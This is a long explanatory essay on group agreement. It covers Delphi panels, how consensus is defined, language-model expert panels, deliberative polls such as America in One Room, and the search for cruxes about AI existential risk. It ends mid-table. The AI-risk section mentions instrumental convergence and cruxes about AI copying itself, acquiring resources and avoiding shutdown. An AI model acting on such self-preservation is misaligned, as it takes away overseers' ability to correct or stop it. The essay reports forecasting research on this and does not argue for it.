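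Confidence might help panellists with better answers to keep them. In an earlier study of forecasts for Australian rules football, Bolger and other colleagues found evidence that people who are less confident than the rest of their group change their answers more. They found no such pattern in the 2023 experiment, but participants weren't told how confident the others were. Bolger and Wright warn that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise.

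### The reasons panellists give

Medical researchers often use Delphi panels to choose which results every trial of a treatment should report, such as survival, pain or whether patients can go back to work. In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* (2020), Fish, MacLennan and colleagues studied three such panels on cancer treatments. In all, 967 patients and health professionals completed both rounds. They scored the importance of each item from 1 to 9, and those who moved a score across an important threshold could explain why.

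Of the 2,068 reasons for changing a score that the researchers could classify, 23% were about having time to reflect. Another 21% were about seeing the question from someone else's point of view, which the researchers call vicarious thinking. About two thirds of these mentioned other people's scores. Health professionals gave such reasons more often than patients did, and many said that the patients' scores had influenced them. This kind of change looks more like persuasion than conformity, because a surgeon who learns that patients care a great deal about a side effect has learned something relevant.

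Across the three panels, the number of items that reached consensus rose from 32 to 40, including one that the organisers added after the first round. Between 9% and 31% of the members dropped out between rounds, which can change the percentage agreeing on an item even if nobody who stays changes a score. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know why they changed their minds, or may give the reason they think researchers want to hear. Members may also find it easier to write that they thought about an item again than to admit that being in the minority influenced them.

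Panellists with something at stake may be less willing to change their opinions. *Policy experts' propensity to change their opinion along Delphi rounds* (Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori, 2016) followed a panel assessing reforms to agriculture and forestry policy. The majority's position prompted panellists to change their opinions, but representatives of interest groups stuck to theirs more than officials, researchers and people from non-governmental organisations did. Age, gender and education made no clear difference.

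According to the theory of holdouts, keeping the same answer between rounds is a sign of knowledge. A farmers' representative may well know more about farming than the rest of the panel, but may also keep the same answer because the farmers they represent expect it. If so, the group's answer can shift toward the interest group's position as other panellists revise theirs, even though nobody has given a better argument. Organisers could check for this by reporting changes separately for each type of panellist.

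### How much agreement counts as consensus

Organisers of medical panels usually want to report which items reached consensus, so they have to define consensus. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 studies, 81% of which defined it as a percentage of panellists who agreed. There is no standard percentage. One review covered in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, found cut-offs from 20% to 100%.

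Researchers with small panels have made opposite choices about how much agreement to require. *Consensus-based guidelines for emotional intelligence interventions for first-year higher education students* set the cut-off at 60%, partly because its panel had only 12 members and a strict rule might have excluded useful ideas. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* also had a small panel, but set the cut-off at 85% to make sure that the agreement was robust. In a panel of 12, the first rule requires 8 people to agree and the second requires 11.

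Webbe, Allin and colleagues (2023), in *How to reach agreement*, measured how much such choices matter. They took the final scores from two panels that had each rated possible trial results from 1 to 9, and applied nine published definitions of consensus to them. One panel was concerned with gastroschisis, a birth defect in which the bowel is outside the body, and the other with the care of newborn babies. Four of the nine definitions show the range:

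| Definition of consensus | Gastroschisis items (of 87) | Newborn care items (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% of participants score the item above 7 | 7 | 5 |
| In each group, more than 70% score it 7–9 and fewer than 15% score it 1–3 | 18 | 15 |
| More than 75% of participants score it 7–9 | 25 | 21 |
| The median score in every group is 7–9 | 39 | 44 |

Each row of this table applies a different definition of agreement to the same scores. A researcher who saw the scores before choosing a definition could report agreement on 5 aspects of newborn care or on 44, so Webbe and colleagues recommend fixing the definition in advance, as in preregistration, and keeping to it.

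The questionnaire affects the result too. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75% cut-off for consensus. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, partly because the researchers counted different numbers of points as agreement. In another experiment, panellists were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed that more than 75% agreed. An item that just passes 75% in one round may gain support in the next because it passed.

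*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) proposes replacing the single percentage with four classes of result: strong, conditional, operational and divergent. This would preserve some information that a cut-off discards, though someone would still have to decide where each class begins.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement in the final round of a Delphi panel can be strong or weak evidence, depending on whether the experts answered independently, and the final answers alone don't show whether they did. Suppose five experts all say that a claim is true, and each would be twice as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. If they answered independently, the five likelihood ratios multiply to 32 under Bayes's rule, and someone who started at 50% should become about 97% confident. If four of them copied the fifth, there is only one piece of evidence, and the same person should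 be only 67% confident.

The first round is therefore the best place to look for independent agreement, because the panellists haven't yet seen each other's answers. Even then, experts who trained together and read the same journals are not fully independent. Comparing the answers with a second panel's gives a further check. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, discuss a study in which two panels of security experts estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware. The panels' average answers differed by 16.6 percentage points, so close agreement within either panel would have been a poor guide to what other experts think.

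Agreement in later rounds can also be good evidence if people moved because of a reason that others can check. If the engineers' summary had mentioned the waiting list, any of them could have phoned the factory, and all five might have ended up near 40 weeks. The spread would have shrunk as it does when people conform, but the engineers would have resolved their disagreement. Bolger and Wright recommend collecting detailed reasons and making sure panellists consider them. The 2023 experiment suggests this won't be enough when the reasons are only arguments about what might happen, which nobody can check in time.

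When a panel answers a question of value, such as which side effects matter most, organisers have no right answer to compare its answer with. The panel's agreement may still be useful, because a trial needs a list that patients and doctors will accept. But that agreement shows what this panel will accept under a particular rule, and another panel might accept something else.

### Panels made of language models

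A Delphi study with people can take months, so researchers have begun to replace the experts with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave copies of a model different professional roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had another copy summarise their answers between rounds. They tested accuracy by asking the panels to estimate how often various AI agents had succeeded at hacking tasks, where the true rates were known. Without feedback, panels built on the two strongest models were off by about 5 percentage points on average, far less than the error from simple rules such as guessing the average of the other agents' success rates.

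However, feedback greatly reduced the disagreement between copies of the same model playing different roles. On one set of questions, their answers differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after they saw a summary. Different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the differences between models, because the final spread understates it.

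The researchers could tell from the written reasons that part of one disagreement was about what a question meant, which they could not have discovered from the numbers alone. On a question about ransom payments, the AI panels gave much lower figures than human experts had. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Most of the AI panellists had multiplied the two, which gives the average over all victims, but the question was about those who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, one model's panel came within 6% of the human experts' median.

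Adding copies of one model to a panel adds little independent evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 "virtual experts" with 40 different roles, all played by the same small OpenAI model. If they share a mistaken assumption, all 50 may repeat it, and the panel will report a strong consensus.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, found that AI agents reached full agreement more often than the people they stood in for. The study used 100 groups of people who had discussed a card puzzle with a known right answer online, in open discussions rather than Delphi panels. Shao created an AI agent for each person that started from that person's first answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85%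 of the agent groups in a model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed in nearly every group, but in 74% of the groups they agreed on a wrong answer. Shao also ran the original puzzle without letting the agents see each other's messages. Full agreement among the chat agents fell from 87% of groups to 31%, so most of their agreement came from influencing each other. Among the reasoning agents it fell only from 100% to 91%, so they would have agreed almost as often without discussion.

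## Voters who deliberate for a weekend

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Participants talk to each other, unlike the members of a Delphi panel, who are kept apart so that they can't press each other to agree. But poll participants keep their final answers private and aren't asked to reach agreement, so if their opinions converge, it isn't because they were trying to produce a joint answer.

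James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the method and owns the trademark on its name. He and his colleagues have also written much of the research on it, so comparisons with control groups are an important check on their results.

### Why discussion might push people apart

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2009) describes an experiment in which small groups of French citizens discussed their president and American foreign aid. People who had liked the president liked him more afterwards, and people who had mildly distrusted American intentions came to distrust them much more. Sunstein calls this tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further after talking the law of group polarisation.

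Sunstein gives two reasons why like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. Suppose five neighbours are each mildly annoyed by a planned cycle lane, all for different reasons. After an evening together, each has heard four new complaints and nothing in the lane's favour. They have also seen how annoyed the others are, and none of them wants to be the least annoyed.

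A deliberative poll is designed to block both effects. The organisers assign people to groups at random, so most groups contain supporters and opponents. The briefing gives arguments for and against each proposal, and moderators try to cover all of them without hinting at their own views. Nobody votes or raises a hand during the discussion, and people give their final answers in a confidential questionnaire.

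Discussion doesn't reliably increase or reduce polarisation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers, about half of which reported more polarisation after deliberation and half less.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at an event called America in One Room, and 523 of them completed it. Another 844 voters filled in essentially the same questionnaires at about the same times, but got no briefing and had no organised discussions. The main results are in a paper by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

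The voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 all weekend and alternated between 90-minute discussions and sessions with experts who held different views. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers focused on 26 proposals they classed as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans began at opposite ends of the scale, and in each party, most members who took a position were on the same side as those at the extreme.

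The researchers report that the parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, though their item-by-item figures show a narrower gap on 23. They count the change as significant on 19. The 19 include rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, even though the gap there shrank too little to be significant. Republican support for rejoining rose from 23% to 62%, so both parties ended up in favour.

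| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn child | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
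| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.9 → 3.21 | 7.0 → 6.47 | 3.07 → 3.26 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

Averaged over all 26 proposals, the gap fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0. That is a large drop for one weekend, but about three quarters of the disagreement remained.

Democrats and Republicans also came to view each other more warmly. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Ratings in the control group hardly changed.

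### Why some gaps closed and others did not

In Dallas, both parties' averages moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 proposals, though sometimes by very little, so it was unusual for the parties to converge by meeting in the middle. For example, Democrats already opposed admitting fewer refugees, and they opposed it more after the weekend. The gap shrank because Republicans moved even more in that direction.

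This partly resembles the parallel movement that Coppock found in experiments on political persuasion, though there the gap stayed about the same. The scale may explain some of the difference. When an argument pushes everyone towards one end of a scale, the party already near that end has little room to move, so the gap narrows. Democrats began at 8.74 on continuing a programme that protects people who came to the country illegally as children, so their average could rise by at most 1.26 points. It rose by 0.51, while the Republican average rose from 4.64 to 6.11.

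The largest changes came where people seem to have encountered a consideration that mattered by their own standards. Democrats worried about how much some of their party's proposals would add to the national debt, and about setting a single national minimum wage despite local differences. Democratic support for the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and their perspectives became part of the discussion on immigration. The gap between the parties narrowed by about a third on average across the five immigration proposals.

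On the environment, the gap narrowed by only about 9%. The Green New Deal, a plan for major public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, is the hardest case to explain. Democrats who worried about debt barely changed their views on it, though its expense might have put them off, and Republicans became more opposed. One guess is that people can argue about whether a $15 minimum wage is too high for rural Mississippi, while a broad programme with a famous name gives them fewer specifics to discuss. The paper doesn't test this or any other explanation.

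Discussion can change people's views on climate policy, though. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports on an online event in 2021 at which 962 people discussed only climate and energy. Republican support for many proposals rose from around 35% to 55% or more. The researchers classed 27 questions as polarised, and answers to 22 of them changed significantly compared with a control group of 661 people. The researchers used a looser definition of polarised than in Dallas because only nine questions met the original one. People may have changed their views more because the whole event was about one topic, but the two events also differed in format, year and questions.

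The size of the initial gap also matters. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 Dallas proposals that were not extremely polarised. The initial gap on capital gains tax was just 1.74 points, so there was less to close.

### People who start at 0 or 10

Fishkin and colleagues also looked separately at party members who began at the ends of the scale. These people ended up closer together on all 26 proposals, including the Green New Deal. But someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or come down, so any change, including a careless answer, will bring the extremes closer.

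Looking only at the most extreme partisans can be misleading. On capital gains tax, the gap between the most extreme Democrats and Republicans fell from 10 points to 5.4, but the gap between the parties as a whole grew slightly.

In the 2021 climate event, controls at both extremes also moved toward the middle, probably because of regression to the mean, so participants' changes should be compared with those of controls. In Dallas, participants at the extremes changed more than similar controls on all 26 proposals, and the parties as a whole converged significantly more than the controls on 20. So the weekend had an effect, but the raw figures for the extremes exaggerate it.

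### Who comes and what they read

Participants gave up four days to talk politics with strangers, while the controls only had to answer questions, so the participants may have been unusually willing to listen. Before the event, however, the two groups gave almost the same answers about whether people who strongly disagree with them "have good reasons", and they did not differ significantly on five of seven political knowledge questions. That is reassuring, but a questionnaire may not measure how patient people are after a long day of discussion. The participants also knew that the media were interested in the event, which may have encouraged them to be reasonable.

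The briefings are harder to assess. They presented the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal, and experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked them. A voter might oppose a climate treaty because she doesn't trust the people who negotiated it, and a briefing limited to evidence about the treaty may leave that reason out. But if the organisers had included every argument that voters find persuasive, some would have been false.

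The choice of proposals also affects which way opinion seems to move. Participants shifted left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy. An organiser who had asked only about economic proposals could have reported that deliberation makes voters more conservative.

The briefings also left out which party or candidate supported each proposal. The savings bond was a central promise of Senator Cory Booker, who was then running for the Democratic nomination, but the briefing for the Dallas voters did not mention him. This probably helped them consider the proposals on their merits. It also meant that they practised on an easier task than they would face at home, where nearly every proposal is associated with a party.

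### Influence inside the small groups

If Sunstein's law held in deliberative polls, most groups would end up further towards the side they began on. Data from 21 of these polls, mostly in Britain and the United States, cover 372 small groups and 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The group's average became more extreme in 45% of these combinations. Opinions within the group became more alike in about 60%, but the typical change in their spread was tiny.

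Groups also did not tend to adopt the views of their more privileged members. Their average views moved towards the initial view of the men, the better educated or the richer members in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the comparison. Siu, who helped to run America in One Room, likewise concludes that in well-structured deliberations, unequal skill and status don't lead to unequal influence. These findings are averages, so privileged members may well have dominated a few of the 372 groups, as long as others moved the opposite way.

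Participants did change their minds. Across the 21 polls, the average person moved about two points on a ten-point scale, and the average opinion on an issue shifted by nearly one point. But these shifts didn't consistently favour the extremes or the views of privileged members.

### Information with and without discussion

Posting the briefing to people and skipping the weekend would be cheaper. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, tested something close to this in Tanzania, which had discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual economic output. They surveyed about 2,000 adults on what the country should do with the gas. According to the trial's registration, *Deliberative Democracy and Resource Rents in Tanzania*, they picked some of these people at random to receive information about the gas and the policy options.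 They then picked some of that group, again at random, to attend a national event as well. The information included a documentary video, and the event lasted two days.

Both groups learned about the same amount, as measured by a test. But the people who only got the information did not detectably change their opinions on any of the topics, while those who also deliberated did. They became more supportive of selling gas abroad instead of subsidising fuel at home, and of independent oversight of the money. They turned sharply against paying the proceeds directly to citizens, a policy that some economists recommend.

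The event had no such effect on whether people wanted to spend or save the gas money. Most Tanzanians wanted to spend it, mainly on health and education, although economists often warn countries against spending this kind of windfall too fast. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* reports that deliberation did not change that preference. The voters had heard the case for saving and apparently still thought that clinics and schools should come first. Their disagreement with the economists may be about what matters, in which case more facts about gas would not settle it.

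The researchers also assigned moderators to groups at random and found no sign that people drifted towards their moderator's opinions. People also did not drift towards the view most of their group had started with.

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report an earlier experiment inside a deliberative poll about airport expansion and revenue-sharing around New Haven, Connecticut. Fishkin and colleagues cite it and the Tanzanian trial as evidence that information alone changes opinions little or not at all, and they warn that information alone can make partisans more entrenched. Guess and Coppock's experiments count against that warning, since people on both sides moved towards the evidence they read, even without discussion.

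People at the Tanzanian event talked to fellow citizens, questioned national experts and spent two days on a subject that the others may have thought about for an hour. Any of these could have changed their minds, so the trial doesn't show that the discussion did. To separate these effects, researchers would need a group that hears the experts and has as much time to think, but doesn't discuss anything.

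### Whether people change places

A smaller gap between two parties doesn't show how individuals moved. Suppose Maria rates a proposal 8 and Tom rates it 3. If both drift towards the middle, Maria might end at 7 and Tom at 4. People who only wanted to fit in would have done the same. The gap also shrinks if Maria ends at 4 and Tom at 6, but then at least one of them has probably reconsidered.

Goyal and colleagues measured how often pairs of people change order in their opinions, which they call opinion mixing. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs who kept their order minus the share who changed it. It is 1 if nobody changes places and 0 if as many pairs swap as stay. The data came from two online deliberative polls run with Meta, one in 2022 about virtual worlds and one in 2023 about generative AI. The first had 6,342 participants in 32 countries.

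In both polls, people who deliberated changed places relative to one another more than controls did, on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, but the difference was small. On a typical question in 2022, the correlation between first and second answers was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls. With ties broken at random, this means about 62 in 100 pairs of people kept their order after deliberating, compared with 65 among controls, who only answered the same questions twice. Most of the reshuffling therefore had nothing to do with deliberation. The extra reshuffling among participants could have come from persuasion or from people leaving the discussion confused.

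Opinions in the control group became less spread out on almost every question, although nobody had given its members any information. Among participants in 2022, the spread shrank on 43 questions and grew on 28, and the typical reduction was smaller than in the control group. In 2023, the typical reduction was larger among participants. Without a control group, the organisers could have credited the discussions for the 2022 convergence, even though it was stronger among people who did not attend.

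Goyal and colleagues also studied a third event, with 617 participants from American colleges, and used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the transcripts. Where more of the statements supported a proposal, the group's opinion moved further in its favour, even among people who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes. Whether the points were new made no detectable difference.

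The researchers see this as a sign that people take up well-reasoned arguments. Sunstein would predict roughly the same result, because a group that hears more arguments for one side moves toward that side. The event also had no control group, so people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in line with their new views.

### Ten months later

The voters went home from Dallas to a presidential campaign and, a few months later, a pandemic. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed them again in July 2020, and 491 replied. The researchers combined the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). These are the participants' average scores, from *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*:

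| Subject | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Less than a third of the change remained on immigration, and about a sixth on foreign policy. The researchers say the long-term effects on policy views "appear to wash out" once they compare participants with controls, so health care may not be the exception it looks like. The table shows the average participant's position, not the gap between the parties. However, people who had moved towards the centre from either side also drifted back towards where they began, and so did their feelings about the other party. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a video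 by the organisers, reports that participants had mostly returned to their old views.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think this defeats the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to tell governments what the public would think after considering an issue properly. A government can act on the result before people forget why they thought it. This is a fair defence of the poll as advice, but it doesn't help much if the aim is to resolve a disagreement.

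Nobody knows why the voters returned to their earlier views. They may have heard better arguments during the campaign, or they may have just been going along with the other participants in Dallas. They may also have forgotten reasons that they would still accept if reminded, in which case they changed back without finding a flaw in the arguments.

The participants' interest in politics persisted more than their opinions did. They followed the campaign more closely than controls did, and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress and to think their own political opinions were worth listening to.

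In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6% of controls. The researchers attribute this gap to a "civic awakening", but they estimate that the leftward shift during the weekend raised the chance of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points. Most of the 15-point gap needs another explanation. The researchers show that differences in who dropped out of the two groups did not cause it, but some of it may have existed before the weekend.

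### A follow-up after three months

A later event in the series, held online, covered how the United States runs its elections. In its *America in One Room* follow-up, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab surveyed more than 500 participants again about three months later and reported that their changes of opinion "largely persist". Support for restoring voting rights to people who leave prison after a felony conviction rose from 50% to 65% at the event, then fell to 58% by the follow-up. Opposition to letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at polling places rose from 49% to 72%, then fell to 59%.

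So about half of each change remained, and the difference from controls was still significant. The organisers present this as a more hopeful result than the one from Dallas, and opinions about election rules may last. But both results could also reflect the same gradual decline, with half the change gone after three months and most of it after ten. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people several times.

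The follow-up also leaves open whether the parties stayed closer together. For six of the results it highlights, it gives figures for both parties at the start and after three months, so the gaps are easy to work out:

| Statement | Gap before (percentage points) | Gap three months later |
|---|---|---|
| States should audit a sample of ballots | 30 | 22 |
| Ranked-choice voting reflects the public's views better | 24 | 21 |
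| Congressional primaries should use ranked-choice voting | 25 | 24 |
| The current system of single-member districts should stay | 23 | 26 |
| Everyone who wants to vote should be able to | 8 | 12 |
| Chief election officials should be nonpartisan professionals | 3 | 10 |

Both parties had become more favourable to ranked-choice voting in primaries, but they were still about as far apart as before. On three of the six statements, the gap was wider than at the start. The organisers selected these statements from a longer survey, so they can't show what happened overall. But on these questions many people changed their minds for at least three months, and the two parties mostly ended up no closer to agreeing.

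## The search for cruxes about AI risk

Discussion can change many people's minds without bringing two sides together, as happened with the voters who discussed election rules. One reason may be that people spend a lot of time on points that wouldn't affect the main question even if everyone agreed on them. Some people therefore start by looking for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main one. Probably the most thorough search so far was about whether AI will destroy humanity. Thoughtful people's estimates of the probability differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

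### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has taught a technique called double crux at its workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree each look for their own cruxes, then for one they share but answer differently, which is the double crux. They discuss that question instead of the original one. It may have a double crux of its own, so they repeat the process until they reach something they can check.

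Suppose Priya and Owen run a café. She wants to open on Mondays and he doesn't, so she asks what would change his mind. "If we took £400," he says. "Below that we'd lose money." Priya says she would drop the idea if they took less than that, so the takings are a crux for both of them. She expects £600, because two hundred people work in the office across the road. "Not on Mondays," says Owen. "They all work from home." Now they have a double crux that they can settle by asking the office's receptionist.

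The receptionist says the office is full on Mondays, and Owen finds that he still doesn't want to open. His reason is that Monday is the only day he can collect his daughter from school, so the takings were never his crux. People who use the technique try to avoid this mistake by imagining that the answer has gone against them and asking whether they would change their minds. Kahneman's experience with Treisman suggests this is hard.

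Double crux also works better when a belief rests on one strong reason, which is an obvious crux, than when it rests on many modest ones. Someone with eight modest reasons may have no crux, because if one turned out to be wrong, the other seven would still be enough to support the belief.

There seems to be no published controlled trial of double crux. The case for it rests mostly on reports from people who teach or use it, and they can't know what an ordinary conversation of the same length would have achieved. A fair test would assign pairs of people at random to double crux or to ordinary discussion, and record how confident they were before and after.

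### A tournament in which neither side moved

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute, 169 forecasters made and discussed predictions in four stages. They included specialists in subjects such as AI and superforecasters, who are generalists with a track record of unusually accurate forecasts.

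The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

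Critics thought the tournament had not given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. Participants had to discuss a dozen other subjects at the same time, and some stopped contributing much. Few of the specialists seemed to know the case for AI risk well, and many of the superforecasters were hearing it for the first time. The institute took these complaints seriously enough to run a second project on AI alone.

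### Eight weeks on one question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the second project, which ran in April and May 2023. The team recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

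The researchers chose people who disagreed. All the sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, where they had spent four months hearing arguments for a higher figure. More persuadable superforecasters might have raised their forecasts above 1% and so been left out of the second project. The researchers found the concerned participants partly through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and looked for people who could present their views clearly.

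The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants from both groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. The pairs summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, much as in double crux. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists.

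| Forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised theirs, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group's view.

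The arguments don't explain much of the change in the concerned group's forecasts. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six who lowered their forecasts said that governments or the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of them halved a forecast of 60%. The project had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the forecasts would have changed anyway.

A few people did change their forecasts because of something they had learned. One concerned participant lowered theirs by about five points after finding that our species' record of driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than expected. One sceptic, however, doubled a forecast because most of the others were higher, citing "wisdom of the crowds". Changes like this one make agreement in a Delphi panel hard to interpret.

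Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement that remained. The two sides might not have understood each other. They might have expected different things to happen by 2030, or in the longer term. Or they might have had different views about how the world works, which would affect their opinions on much more than AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end of the project, participants wrote the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is very hard, and that the case for risk was mostly theoretical. The concerned participants made the same points when they summarised the sceptics' case.

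The concerned group argued that AI was progressing fast, that nobody knew how to make a powerful system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem), and that competition would make companies careless. They also expected instrumental convergence, in which acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful for systems with very different goals. The sceptics reproduced nearly all of these arguments.

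The sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments, though, left out the first point on the group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out the omission. This point is the reverse of the sceptics' own main argument, so it may have been the hardest for them to take in.

The researchers judged how well the summaries matched, and did not directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants complained of misunderstandings. Most were satisfied with the other group, but three of the 11 concerned participants were not. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems closer, since a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it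 convincing. Still, after 80 hours it is hard to argue that the sceptics just hadn't heard the case.

### How much a crux is worth

To test the second explanation, participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each crux, they estimated how likely it was to happen, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers worked out how likely each person would think a catastrophe was if it did not happen.

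They then needed a way to compare cruxes. A crux is of little use if it would change someone's mind completely but will almost certainly never happen. The value of information measures how much a person should expect to learn from the answer, taking both things into account. If u is someone's forecast of a catastrophe now, p is the probability they give the crux, and u₁ and u₀ are what they would believe if it happened and if it didn't, then:

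value of information = p × D(u₁, u) + (1 − p) × D(u₀, u)

D(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much a forecaster's score should improve on average if they change their forecast from y to x and x is the right probability. The score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The researchers chose logarithms because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

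In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the value of this question is only 0.0045, about 2% of what Alice would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. It would still have been among the concerned group's best questions.

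The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. It takes the distance between their forecasts now and subtracts the average distance afterwards:

value of discrimination = G(a, b) − [m × G(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) × G(a₀, b₀)]

Here a and b are the two people's forecasts, and G(a, b) is D(a, b) + D(b, a), which measures the gap between them in a way that treats both people equally. They may disagree about how likely the crux is, so m combines their two probabilities using the geometric mean of the odds. A positive result means they should end up closer together, and a negative one means they should end up further apart.

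The best shared crux asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. There were 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a concerned participant, and for 49 of these pairs no other question promised to close more of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair who had the median result, using invented names:

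| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Forecast if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Forecast if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

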